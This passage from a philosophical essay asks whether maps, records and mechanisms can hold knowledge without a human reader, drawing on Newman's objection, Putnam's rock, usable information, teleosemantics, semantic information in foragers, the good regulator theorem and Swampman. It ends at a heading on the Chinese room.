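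So someone who learns only that *some* relation arranges the things on the windowsill like the three cities has learned only how many things there are. Likewise, if physics consisted only of the claim that some relation gives the world a certain structure, it would be true of any world with the right number of things in it. Newman thought physics must contain more than this, because whether matter consists of atoms is a real question that people have to settle by evidence.

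Banning relations that are just lists, as *S* is, would not help, as Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Newman anticipated the objection that *S* is not a genuine relation, and called such relations "fictitious". But anyone can borrow a genuine relation from elsewhere, for instance by pairing the objects with three dots in a row and letting *S* hold when the first object's dot is to the left of the second's. For the cup, the key and the pebble, "has an English name that comes earlier in the dictionary" is an even easier choice. It is a genuine relation and holds for the same three pairs.

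The defender must then say that the dictionary relation is genuine but unimportant. Newman answered that if we know only which things some relations hold between, we have no basis for ranking their importance.

How much Newman's objection damages the correspondence view depends on what that view claims. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. On the first, we know only that some relations or other have a certain structure, which amounts to knowing only about how many things there are. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold between things, which is far from trivial. Newman said that statements about structure are important when they concern "a given, definite, relation". A chart meets this condition because it pairs "left of" on the paper with "west of" on the ground, so it can be wrong.

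In an intermediate case, observation fixes some of the relations and leaves the others free. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey-Sentence Structuralism, II* (2013) shows that such a theory is true exactly when it can fit everything observable and there are suitably many unobserved things. Suppose readings of the water level are fixed, but the theory's only claim about the moon and its orbit is that something stands in some relations to the readings. The theory then describes the readings but gives hardly any information about the moon.

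Newman's argument therefore does not undermine charts, but it shows that structure alone does not determine which relations it represents. For a chart, a cartographer determines them by convention. Eby's claim holds in its strong form only if something other than a person can determine them.

### Carnap's railway map

In *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (1928), Rudolf Carnap wanted to identify every object of science by its place in a network of relations. According to Winther's *Models and Maps*, Carnap's longest concrete example is a map of the Eurasian railway network. A person can identify a station on it by counting the lines that meet there, then the lines that meet at each neighbouring station, and so on.

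A small invented network shows how this works. Three stations form a triangle. A branch line runs from one corner through an intermediate station to a terminus, and another runs from a different corner directly to a second terminus. The map has six dots, six lines and no names. You can still tell the termini apart, because one is next to a station where two lines meet and the other is next to a station where three lines meet. Every other station also has a description that fits only that station.

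This method can answer Eby's question about which of two similar things a rock is about only if the lines have a fixed meaning, here "joined by rail". A unique position in the network then seems to pick out one thing without an observer to point at it. According to Demopoulos and Friedman, Carnap went further than Russell and wanted to replace *all* non-logical terms with variables. Without the meaning of the lines, the map would show only that there are six things and some relation that forms this pattern among them. By Newman's theorem, any six things, such as six eggs in a box, fit that description.

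Carnap tried to avoid this by restricting the relations to "founded" ones, meaning relations that people can experience. This excludes the eggs, but it also makes the account depend again on someone who has experiences.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam gave a similar argument about processes in *Representation and Reality* (1988). A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving from one to the next, such as a simple traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red.

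A rock sits on a hillside for six minutes. Its exact physical state keeps changing as the sun warms it and the wind blows on it, and Putnam argued that such a system never returns to precisely the same state. We can call its states in successive minutes *s*₁ to *s*₆, and define "red" as "*s*₁ or *s*₄", "green" as "*s*₂ or *s*₅", and "amber" as "*s*₃ or *s*₆". The rock then goes through red, green, amber, red, green and amber, as the rule requires.

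The same argument works for automata other than traffic lights, so Putnam concluded that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton without inputs. If he was right, the rock also runs a digital version of Kelvin's tide predictor, given suitable labels. Craik's proposal that thinking is running a small-scale model would then apply to the rock as well as to an engineer.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's labels describe only what the rock happened to do. If the morning had been colder, a red traffic light would still have turned green, but the rock would have passed through states that have no label. Implementing an automaton requires the right transitions in circumstances that don't arise as well as in those that do.

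Chalmers then found that any object with a reliable internal clock and a part that stays in whatever position it starts in, like a dial, can meet this requirement for every automaton without inputs. He therefore also required that the automaton's states have components, that each component correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and that these parts affect one another as the automaton's rule specifies. Kelvin's machine passes this test because giving the moon's wheel a quarter turn would change the pen's curve according to the formula and leave the sun's contribution unchanged. The rock would fail because none of its parts would play these roles.

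Chalmers's reply requires neither a reader nor a purpose, because what a mechanism would do in other circumstances is a fact about the mechanism. But it doesn't exclude the traces on Flint's computer case. If the object had been somewhere else, those traces would have been different, and this dependence is as real as the camera's. Causal and counterfactual conditions therefore exclude correspondences that somebody invents by relabelling, but not real traces that nobody would call knowledge.

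They may not even be sufficient against relabelling. Melia and Saatsi proposed to defend structural knowledge against Newman's objection by adding phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to its claims. Yudell (2010), in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism*, argues that this works only if we restrict which relations count, a solution Melia and Saatsi had rejected.

### Natural relations and short rules

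David Lewis provided a restriction of this kind in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He held that some properties are *natural*, meaning that things that share them are really alike and that the laws of nature concern them. Mass and electric charge are good candidates, but "being in *s*₁ or *s*₄" is not. Naturalness comes in degrees, and a property is less natural the longer its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. If only fairly natural relations count, the windowsill no longer matches the cities, and this doesn't depend on a person's decision.

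Lewis was willing to consider taking naturalness as basic. Newman would have objected, because he thought it absurd to count "importance" among the unanalysable qualities of the world. A computer file poses a more practical difficulty. It is as good a chart as the paper one, but the relation between charges in memory and points on a coast is far from natural, especially if the file is compressed.

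A rule's length may be a better guide. In the discussion of Flint's essay, Chris Leong suggested looking for the simplest frame that interprets a system as representing certain facts. There are 1,000! ways to pair 1,000 grains of sand with 1,000 street corners in Paris, so specifying one takes log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530 bits. All the information about the match is in the list of pairs, not in the sand. The rule for reading a chart consists of a scale and the direction of north, and it also works for corners its writer never had in mind. A file format may take many pages to describe, but the same description works for every chart in that format.

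By this standard, a correspondence counts as knowledge when people get more information from the pairing than they needed to specify it. With very few objects, a short rule can succeed by luck. The dictionary would put three objects in the desired order one time in six. This standard seems a good answer to the logical argument and doesn't depend on a particular reader, although the length of a rule varies somewhat with the language it is written in.

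The length of a rule for extracting information doesn't explain why some information is inaccessible. "Try every possible divisor" is a very short rule for finding two primes from their product, but for large primes nobody could finish applying it. Another commenter, Chloe Thompson, ran into this problem when she proposed measuring knowledge by how much a map shortens the shortest program that outputs the fact in question. She soon withdrew the proposal because she had confused the length of a program with the time and memory it needs to run.

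### Coarse measurement and bare mutual information

One response to Flint's computer case is to measure less finely. A commenter expected that slightly less precise measurements would lose the information in the case but not the information in the computer's memory. Another noted that a ship would produce the same map of the coastline if it were a few atoms further to the left.

Robustness looks like a real physical difference. We can define it by whether a record withstands the ordinary jostling of molecules, rather than by how sharp a reader's eyes are. DNA is far too small to see, but it passes because the jostling rarely turns one base into another. But footprints, tree rings and Flint's video camera also pass. Robustness therefore helps explain why a record lasts, but not why a model might be better than a record.

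Abram Demski, a researcher who commented on Flint's essays, suggested starting with the most basic definition of knowledge, mutual information, accepting the awkward conclusion that every physical object has some, and then building up to more complicated kinds. For instance, information could count as *accessible* relative to a goal if gaining it makes an object better at achieving that goal. Flint liked the simplicity but replied that somebody then has to say what a goal is. Demski's basic definition involves no reader or purpose, but the next step, which would distinguish a computer from its case, reintroduces a purpose.

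The first step does rule out some cases. One participant asked how knowledge could ever be absent on such a view. It is absent in the stuck thermostat, and cryptography provides a more interesting example.

### The one-time pad and the encrypted chart

Suppose a harbourmaster wants to tell a ship which of two equally likely channels is safe. Let *A* be 1 if the northern channel is safe and 0 if the southern one is. The harbourmaster tosses a fair coin to get a key *B*, which is 0 or 1, and writes down *C* = *A* xor *B*, which is 1 if *A* and *B* differ and 0 if they agree. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad if the key is used only once.

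| Safe channel *A* | Key *B* | Message *C* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely. Someone who finds a message of 1 knows that the truth is in one of the two middle rows, and the northern channel is safe in one of them but not in the other. A message of 0 leaves the same doubt. The uncertainty about *A* is 1 bit both before and after reading *C*, so

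*I*(*A*; *C*) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The key alone is equally useless, because it was a coin toss. But anyone who has both sheets can calculate *A* = *B* xor *C*, so *I*(*A*; *B*, *C*) = 1 bit. If the sheets are in different towns, the two towns together contain information about the channel, but neither does alone. Flint asks whether knowledge is accumulating in *this* region, and that question has no good answer for either sheet.

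A commenter used the pad to defend mutual information against the example of the computer case. Light scatters off many things on its way to the case. If their state is unknown, the traces may resemble a message without its key, and the case has less information than Flint supposed. This is a fair point about the size of the effect, but it doesn't apply to the video camera, which was built to keep the scattering out.

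Now suppose a navy encrypts a chart with RSA, a cipher with a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting, and the encryption adds nothing random. Only one chart could have produced the encrypted text, so the text has full mutual information with the chart. A finder could confirm a lucky guess by encrypting it and comparing the results, but has no feasible way to work out the coast from the text. More paper would help the finder of the one-time message only if it carried information about the key or the channel, whereas the finder of the encrypted chart needs only more computing.

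*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduces its subject with intercepted messages that have high mutual information with an enemy's plans. This holds for messages encrypted with RSA but not with a one-time pad, a difference the example blurs. The theory itself handles both cases well.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu and colleagues begin with a set *V* of prediction rules that a reader is able to apply. Each rule *f* takes some evidence *x* and assigns probabilities to the possible answers *y*. The reader's uncertainty is the smallest average penalty that any rule in *V* can achieve:

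*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = the minimum over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*).

(Strictly, it is the greatest lower bound, as there may be no single best rule.) Usable information is the improvement that the evidence makes possible,

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | no evidence) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

If *V* contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller *V* it can be much less.

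Suppose a clerk has both of the harbourmaster's sheets, *B* and *C*, but can apply only rules that look at one sheet at a time. The clerk's best prediction is still even odds, with a penalty of 1 bit, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0, although the sheets' mutual information with the channel is 1 bit. If a machine then compares the sheets and prints the result on a third, the clerk can read the answer directly. The clerk's usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the mutual information with the channel stays at 1 bit.

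Usable information captures the gain that the earlier measures missed. It explains what people gain by cranking a tide predictor, and why a model can be more useful than the recordings it was built from. It also explains why multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product, since usable information from *X* to *Y* can be far greater than from *Y* to *X*. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) makes a similar correction for neural networks, because a network's internal states have no more mutual information with a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself has.

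Xu and colleagues say that computation creates usable information "in violation of the data processing inequality", the theorem that processing cannot increase mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024) says, more carefully, that the theorem still holds and that processing only makes existing information easier to use.

The drawback of this definition is that *V* depends on the reader. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) states that the amount of usable information depends on the predictive model as well as on the representation. This reply therefore brings back a reader, but the reader need not be human. *V* is only a set of functions, so the clerk could be a simple circuit.

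However, the rules in *V* need some limits. If *V* includes a rule with the navy's secret key built in, the encrypted chart is perfectly usable. A rule with a whole chemistry textbook built in might make an ordinary rock seem to contain chemistry. The length of the rules matters again, because a long enough rule can supply the content that the map was supposed to provide.

Flint's two objects from space then differ in a way that doesn't depend on who finds them. Readers of quite modest ability could learn a great deal about spaceship design from the manual, but they would learn almost nothing from the recorder until they became extremely powerful. This would be true even if no reader ever arrived, which removes most of Flint's worry about relativity. Ability isn't a single scale, though, and a creature without sight might learn nothing from the pictures.

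The comparison also depends on *Y*, the question the reader is trying to answer. A strong enough reader would learn more from the recorder than from the manual about the composition of a particular star that the recorder passed. The manual is more informative only on questions like how to build a spaceship. The aliens who wrote it had such a question in mind, but the formula does not determine which questions matter.

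## The view that a correspondence becomes knowledge through use

One way to decide which questions matter is to look at what a map is for. On this view, a correspondence can become knowledge only when some system uses it to do something. A computer's memory and its case may both hold traces of where an object lies, but the computer acts on its memory, and nothing uses the traces in the case.

On this view, use requires a purpose, and people are the obvious source of purposes. The view's defenders answer that a purpose can also come from natural selection, from learning, or from whatever a system needs in order to last. If they are right, knowledge can exist without a person.

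### Alarm calls and the monkeys that hear them

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan set out the best-known account of this kind in *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984). Her account starts from the idea that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect for which selection kept earlier things of its type. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, since hearts exist today largely because earlier hearts pumped.

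In *Teleosemantics*, David Papineau applies Millikan's account to the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The monkeys run into the trees when they hear the leopard call, look up when they hear the eagle call, and look down when they hear the snake call. Millikan calls the monkey that gives the call its producer and the monkey that responds its consumer.

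What the leopard call represents depends on when the consumer's response to it did some good. Vervets climb at this call because climbing saved some of their ancestors when a leopard was near, though it wasted a little time when none was. Leopards therefore help explain why the response exists, and on Millikan's account this makes the call about leopards. The call is true if a leopard is nearby and false otherwise.

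Eby held that a map is about something only if an observer connects it to that thing. Millikan's account also adds a listener to the call and the leopard, but the listener only has to climb and doesn't need a theory of what calls mean.

Millikan's account makes error possible, which a bare correspondence does not. Suppose a young vervet gives the leopard call when it sees a warthog. If a call were about whatever caused it, this would be a true call about a warthog. On Millikan's account it is a false call about a leopard, because warthogs played no part in making the response to the call useful. The call is about a leopard even if there is none nearby. This answers an old argument that aboutness cannot be a physical relation because people can think about things that don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* attributes that argument to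 Roderick Chisholm.

A monkey's alarm call can be about leopards even if most calls are false. Suppose a monkey loses 1 unit of food by climbing a tree, and an average of 100 units by staying on the ground when a leopard is nearby. Climbing is then the better choice whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1 in 100, so selection could preserve the response even if 19 out of 20 calls were false alarms. Such a call would fall far short of Dretske's standard, which requires a signal to raise the probability of a leopard to 1.

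It would be odd, though, to say that a monkey *knows* there is a leopard because it has heard a call that is usually wrong. Functions determine what a map is about and when it is mistaken, but knowledge also seems to need the kind of dependable connection that Armstrong and Dretske described. Both ideas apply to the stuck thermostat. Its sensor still has the function of tracking the temperature but is failing to do so, even though the reading happens to be right.

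The history that gives a signal its function narrows down what the signal is about, but doesn't always leave a single answer. In the vervets' past, leopards were also dangers that climbing avoided, so selection would have favoured the same response whether the signal meant "leopard" or "danger that climbing avoids". Philosophers have argued at length about a similar case, the frog that snaps at small dark moving objects. Millikan thinks the frog's visual state represents food, and Karen Neander thinks it represents something small, dark and moving.

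### Where the purposes come from

The word "function" does not reintroduce a person here, because a function in Millikan's sense is a historical fact that implies nothing about what anybody ought to do. A thing also keeps its function when it can't perform it. Biologists can call a pineal gland defective when it cannot secrete melatonin because secreting melatonin is still its function. Millikan's main reason for defining functions by history, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, is that definitions based only on the present deal badly with such cases.

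History alone is too loose a test of function. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man gripping an electrified pole. His grip lets current run through him, and the current stops him from letting go, so on Wright's original definition the function of his grip is to conduct electricity. Most defenders of historical functions avoid this result by requiring a process of selection, and there was no selection among grips.

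Artefacts are a harder case for anyone who wants to keep people out of the account. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* gives the example of a screwdriver that somebody uses to drive a particular screw into a particular piece of wood. Driving that screw becomes a *derived* function, which the tool inherits from the user's intention. A chart or an ordinary thermostat would get its function in a similar way, which is close to Eby's remark that the "wanting" of a thermostat is in its maker. Eby said much the same about people, whose purposes would then belong to natural selection, which has none. Millikan would reply that selection can give a brain functions without wanting anything.

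This kind of selection also need not involve genes or long periods. Some defenders accept functions that come from conditioning, or from a brain keeping some neural connections and losing others. On their view, a machine that adjusted its own parts by trial and error could have functions that no designer intended, though somebody may have decided what counted as success.

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) combines functions of this sort with a stricter account of the correspondences. On Shea's account, a system has a task function if it robustly produces some outcome across a range of inputs and circumstances, and either the outcome's past consequences have stabilised it or somebody designed the system to produce it. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the organism's own survival can stabilise an outcome. Shea holds that the system's internal states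 get their content from the relations to the world that explain how the system achieves the outcome. These relations can be correlations, like the one between a thermometer's reading and the temperature of its room, or structural correspondences.

The rat's brain gives the clearest example of a structural correspondence. Some of its cells fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. A resting rat can activate these cells in sequence, and it seems to use the sequences to choose a route before it sets off. The tendency of cells to activate one another corresponds to the nearness of the places, and the mechanism that picks the route is sensitive to this relation between the cells. The choice of route doesn't depend on their other relations, such as how far apart they are in the skull.

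This is a good answer to Newman's objection. In the rat, the mechanism that uses the cells determines which relations they represent, without a mapmaker's convention.

### Scrambling what a forager knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. They test for it by destroying some of the correlation between the system and its environment and seeing whether the system then persists less well. They wanted a definition that ignores a system's history, so that scientists could apply it to a synthetic organism or a sample from an alien planet.

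Let *X* be the state of the system at the start and *Y* the state of its environment, with joint probabilities *p*(*x*, *y*). Complete scrambling replaces these with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*). In effect, every bird keeps its memories of where it hid its food, but somebody shuffles the birds among the forests. The system and its environment then run forward for a chosen time, and *V* measures how well the system has survived. The value of the information is

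Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

Birds shuffled among locations starve, so their information about their surroundings has a high value. Rocks shuffled among fields crumble no faster than before, and hurricanes moved to other patches of equally warm sea keep going, so their correlations with their surroundings have almost no value.

To measure the amount of semantic information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble more selectively. A function *φ* puts the states of the environment into groups, and the system loses its ability to tell apart states in the same group. The semantic information is the least information that can remain with no loss of viability:

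*S* = the minimum over *φ* of *I*(*X*; *φ*(*Y*)), subject to *V*(scrambled by *φ*) = *V*(actual).

Their example is a forager that starts in the middle of a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them, and the forager knows which. It walks towards the food and eats as soon as it is in the same place or the next one. It begins with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But if the food is in place 2, 3 or 4, the forager can eat without moving, so it loses nothing if somebody scrambles the differences among those three. The remaining groups have probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which gives

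*S* = −2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 1.37 bits.

Nearly one bit of the forager's information is useless to it. The starvation rates below show the effect of other scramblings. They assume that a forager picks a target at random from the group containing the food and never switches to another.

| Places the forager can still tell apart | Bits left | Foragers that starve |
|---|---|---|
| all five | 2.32 | none |
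| 1, then 2–4, then 5 | 1.37 | none |
| 1–3 from 4–5 | 0.97 | 7% |
| 2–4 from the two ends | 0.97 | 20% |
| none | 0 | 24% |

Mutual information does not capture the difference between the third and fourth rows. Both have the same number of bits, but three times as many foragers starve in the fourth, where a forager knows only that its food is at one end or the other and so goes the wrong way half the time.

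Kolchinsky and Wolpert themselves measure viability by low entropy rather than by counting survivors. By one estimate, only around one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of a bacterium's atoms is a living bacterium, so a system whose possible states spread out is almost certainly dead. By this measure, the forager's information accounts for about 22.1 bits of viability, or 9.5 for each bit it holds. Information can also save far more energy than it takes to acquire. Acquiring a bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and a bit that tells an animal which of two places holds a million-joule hamburger saves half a million joules on average.

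In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the definition to a more realistic forager, which moves across a plane, burns fuel and turns towards food when its sensor detects some. They added error to the direction of its turns and simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 levels of error. Small errors made almost no difference to how long the forager lived, but beyond a threshold its life expectancy fell sharply. Small errors probably matter little because the forager only has to pass near the food. If it senses food 10 metres away and can collect anything within 1 metre of its path, a heading that is wrong by less than about 6 degrees still brings it close enough. Specifying a heading that precisely takes about 5 bits, and more precision would not help the forager reach the food.

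The definition is less convincing on error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a system misrepresents the world when its information has negative value, as with a mutant bacterium that senses where food is and swims away from it. But the bacterium seems to have the facts right and act on them badly. Millikan distinguishes a false call from a foolish response to a true one, and on her account a single call can be false even if calls help on the whole.

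A scientist also has to choose the measure of viability, the period of time and the line between system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this, but hope that scientists can eventually derive these choices from the dynamics, for instance by looking for the divisions of the world that give the most semantic information. Having to choose doesn't seem to rule out knowledge without people, since how long foragers live without their information is a fact even if nobody chooses to study that period.

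The choice of system matters for artefacts. A tide machine doesn't last longer because its settings match Liverpool's water, and a burglar alarm protects the silver, not itself. Taken alone, they have little or no semantic information on this definition. To find more, we have to treat something larger as the system, such as the harbour with its machine and its pilots, and that system includes people. A robot that had to find its own fuel would not have this problem.

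### Moving the go-kart

Flint arrived at a similar test after his definitions based on mutual information had failed. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) begins with a computer that has to send a message to a satellite and has enough power to transmit only once. At first the computer has no estimate of the satellite's position, but it would probably succeed wherever the satellite was, because it still has time to make observations. As observations come in, it settles on an estimate. Just before it transmits, it will succeed if the satellite is at the estimated position and fail if the satellite is almost anywhere else.

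Knowledge therefore makes the computer *less* robust, which is surprising because people usually think of knowledge as giving them more options. A system that acts on what it knows relies on the world being a certain way. Flint compares the computer to a person from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. The person can now cope much better in the actual world, but would do worse than before in a world full of search engines that give false answers.

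Flint's test measures how much a system relies on its information about its environment being right. He proposed that a system has knowledge of its environment to the extent that, across many similar environments, it does worse after a "kidnap", a sudden switch into a different environment, than if it had started there. For example, a go-kart's computer might use a camera to work out the shape of each corner and plan a line through it. If a right-hand corner were replaced with a left-hand one as the kart entered it, the kart would take the left-hander worse than if it had approached that corner in the ordinary way. A kart that drives straight until it bumps into a wall, corrects a little and drives on would get round the left-hander just as it would have without the switch.

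A third kart drives like the second one but records all its sensor data on a hard drive. It has more mutual information with the track than the kart that plans, which is why Flint's earlier definitions failed. Moving it to another corner doesn't change how it drives, so by the new test it has no more knowledge than the kart that bumps into walls.

The test gives sensible results for all three karts, but it also gives a positive result in cases where "knowledge" seems the wrong word. A sheep that has grown a thick fleece over a cold winter would suffer more if moved to the tropics than a sheep that had spent the winter there. By Flint's test, the fleece is knowledge of the cold. Millikan's account can exclude it, because the fleece's function is to keep the sheep warm and no part of the sheep uses it as a sign of the weather. The test can also give a negative result where there is knowledge.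 A kart that could instantly work out a new corner would lose nothing by being moved, however much it knew about the old one.

### What a regulator has to contain

Some people think a theorem makes all this testing unnecessary. Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. If they had proved it, anything that controlled its surroundings well enough would contain a map of them, without a person having to put it there.

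Suppose the water level in a basin depends on the tide, which is high half the time and low the other half, and on whether a pump is running. At high tide the level is 5 metres with the pump on and 7 with it off. At low tide it is 3 metres with the pump on and 5 with it off. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimises the entropy of the outcome, which here is the water level. A pump that runs only at high tide keeps the level at 5 metres, so the entropy is zero.

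The proof shows that an optimal regulator can always take this form. Suppose a regulator sometimes runs the pump at high tide and sometimes doesn't, with different results. At high tide, it could instead always produce whichever of the two results is more common overall. This would make the outcomes more uneven and so reduce their entropy, which means the original regulator was not optimal. If the result is the same either way, we can remove the variation. The simplest optimal regulator therefore has one action for each state of the system, which gives a mapping *h* from the system's states to the regulator's actions.

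In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. A sea wall higher than any tide has the same "action" for every state of the sea, which still counts as a mapping. If the wall keeps the water level behind it constant, it is an optimal regulator and, by this definition, a model of the sea. A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding, for example by flooding the basin to the same depth every day. Conant and Ashby remarked that one could make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, and acknowledged that some equally good regulators are not models, though these are more complex than they need to be.

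John Wentworth argues in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the original paper's title and summary are seriously misleading. The proof assumes that the regulator already has perfect information about the system, so it never has to reconstruct anything. The theorem supports only the claim that an optimal regulator without unnecessary randomness *behaves like* one that works out the state of the system and then acts on it, and a lookup table could behave that way too.

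Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must contain a model. The regulator receives information in two stages and has to store something from the first until the second, keeping as little as it can while still acting optimally. The later information determines its task, and the possible tasks are varied enough that, for any two different estimates of the system's state, at least one task calls for different actions. A harbour pilot who surveys the channels by day without knowing which ships will come at night is roughly in this position. Wentworth proves that, under these conditions, what the regulator stores must match, one to one, the probabilities that its first observations give to the possible states of the system, so it must drop any detail that doesn't change those probabilities.

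This gives another reason, besides ease of reading, why a model might be better than a collection of recordings. A pilot who kept every sounding could act just as well but would need more storage. But no real system is optimal, and few face tasks as varied as the proof requires, so the result gives a reason to expect models in capable systems but doesn't guarantee them.

### The chart that goes down with the ship

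Flint abandoned his fourth definition, which based knowledge on action, because of a counterexample. A ship's crew sail along a coast and draw an accurate chart of it, but the ship sinks before anyone has used the chart or shown it to anybody. No action ever depended on the chart, so under this definition the ship never accumulated any knowledge of the coast. Yet anyone who had boarded the ship could have watched an accurate map taking shape, and Flint thought it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge.

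Historical accounts of function deal with this case fairly easily, because a thing can have a function that it never performs. Almost no sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function. Charts are for guiding ships, and this one could have been accurate or inaccurate whether or not it reached a port. However, it gets this function from the people who drew it. To remove them, we would need an uncrewed survey vessel whose mapping system had acquired its function through selection or learning. The same reply would then apply.

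Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition also gives a reasonable answer if we apply it to more than one ship, since it concerns a distribution of systems. Scrambling the chart on a ship that is about to sink makes no difference to that ship, but shuffling the charts of all surveying ships would make more of them run aground. The lost chart therefore belongs to a useful type. The answer depends on which ships we include, though, and two scientists might include different ones.

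A comment by Wentworth on Flint's essay suggests what may be the best reply, because it replaces actual use with possible use. In ordinary economic models, a person chooses an action based on what they know. Wentworth instead imagines a medieval smith who chooses an action for every kind of iron that might arrive, but who must choose the same action for any two kinds the smith can't tell apart. A sheet of paper with different marks for different kinds of iron removes this constraint as soon as the smith has it, even if the forge burns down that night. Similarly, once the sailors had a chart, they could have steered differently for different coasts, and the sinking doesn't change what they could have done before it.

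Possible use, however, requires a possible user. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, thought that people count the chart as knowledge because they expect there to be agents around who can read charts. He argued that a definition based only on the arrangement of the chart's atoms would go wrong in odd cases, and that it would need to include a model of the surroundings to determine who might read the chart. Whether a chart contains knowledge would then depend partly on its surroundings. If nothing in the world could ever use a chart, an account based on use gives no obvious reason to call it knowledge.

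### Swampman and the alarm that nobody made

If functions come from history, two things that are exactly alike can differ in what they represent. Donald Davidson described an extreme case in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, the tree turns into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because it has never met them, and that it has no thoughts.

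Many people find this hard to believe, and *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* lists the theories of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander among those that this intuition threatens. Eby independently raised a similar case with his alarm system formed by chance, and asked whether its preferences would be about reality. On Millikan's account, the alarm has no function, so nothing in it represents burglars, even if it rings at every break-in.

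Millikan can reply that she never set out to capture what people intuitively mean by "function". She offered a theoretical definition, and it is reasonable to judge such a definition by how much it explains. A chemist who says that water is H₂O need not worry that some people would call a different clear liquid "water". This seems fair, but a critic can say that history seems to add nothing to an explanation of behaviour. Swampman finds its way to the house just as Davidson would have, and someone predicting its route would ask about its brain, not its ancestors.

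Kolchinsky and Wolpert avoid the problem because their definition uses only what a system and its environment do from now on. Swampman has working eyes, and if scrambling what they take in would make it starve or walk in front of a bus, it has semantic information. Shea's account gives an intermediate answer. Swampman has no stabilised functions when it first appears, but it begins to acquire them as soon as it learns from its actions or they help to keep it alive.

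The example also conflates two kinds of state. Swampman's apparent memories of Davidson's friends are accurate by coincidence, like a chart that formed by chance, so they are not knowledge on any account that requires a dependable connection. But when Swampman looks at a chair, its visual state depends on the chair just as anyone else's would. Similarly, the chance-built alarm had no connection with burglars before it formed, and from then on its ringing depends on whether somebody is climbing through the window, so it carries information about burglars.

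The chance-built alarm has no standard by which it could be wrong. If a loose wire keeps it silent during a break-in, it has not failed as a factory-made alarm would have, but merely stopped doing something it used to do, unless something else about its situation makes ringing its function. A shopkeeper who kept it because it caught thieves would give it that function. On broader accounts of selection, a mindless process that kept the jumbles that rang and discarded the rest would too.

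## The view that a map needs a reader

An alarm built by chance gets its function from the shopkeeper, who is outside it. Eby thought that what a map is about also comes from outside the map. On this view, no arrangement of parts is about anything until somebody takes it to be, so an artefact can hold knowledge only for a reader.

### The rock and the moon

Eby's roundish rock stands for the moon when a teacher puts it on a table to explain an eclipse, although nothing in the rock has changed. Few people would say that the rock is about the moon just because their shapes match. The moon matches the rock equally well, and it isn't about the rock. Eby concluded that aboutness requires two things with matching structure and a third whose own map gives the match some significance. People who leave out the third mistake a property that an observer attributes to a thing for a property of the thing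 itself, which he called the mind projection fallacy.

This is a good argument against mere resemblance, but a weaker one against a tide machine set for Liverpool, because the water there helped to produce the machine's settings and was not affected by them. Eby could answer that this is just another physical relation, which means nothing until somebody finds it significant.

But the same argument casts doubt on his claim that a mechanism can hold "knowledge about the actual territory" with no human present. He could keep the claim by dropping aboutness from knowledge and counting only the match between a mechanism and the world, and the predictions that match makes possible. But then mechanisms could no longer be wrong. The tide machine with the badly rounded gear is mistaken only if it is about the real sea, and a thing that can't be mistaken about the sea can hardly know it.

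The third party could instead be a mechanism. Eby required only an entity with a map, although in one comment he wrote that the source of the attribution had to be a human brain. He also insisted that people are no different in kind from a burglar alarm, and if he was right, he had no grounds for requiring the observer to be a person. A computer that reads the tide machine's curve and opens a lock gate could be the observer. This seems the better way for him to keep both claims, but it raises the question of what connects the computer's own states to the sea.

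### The Chinese room

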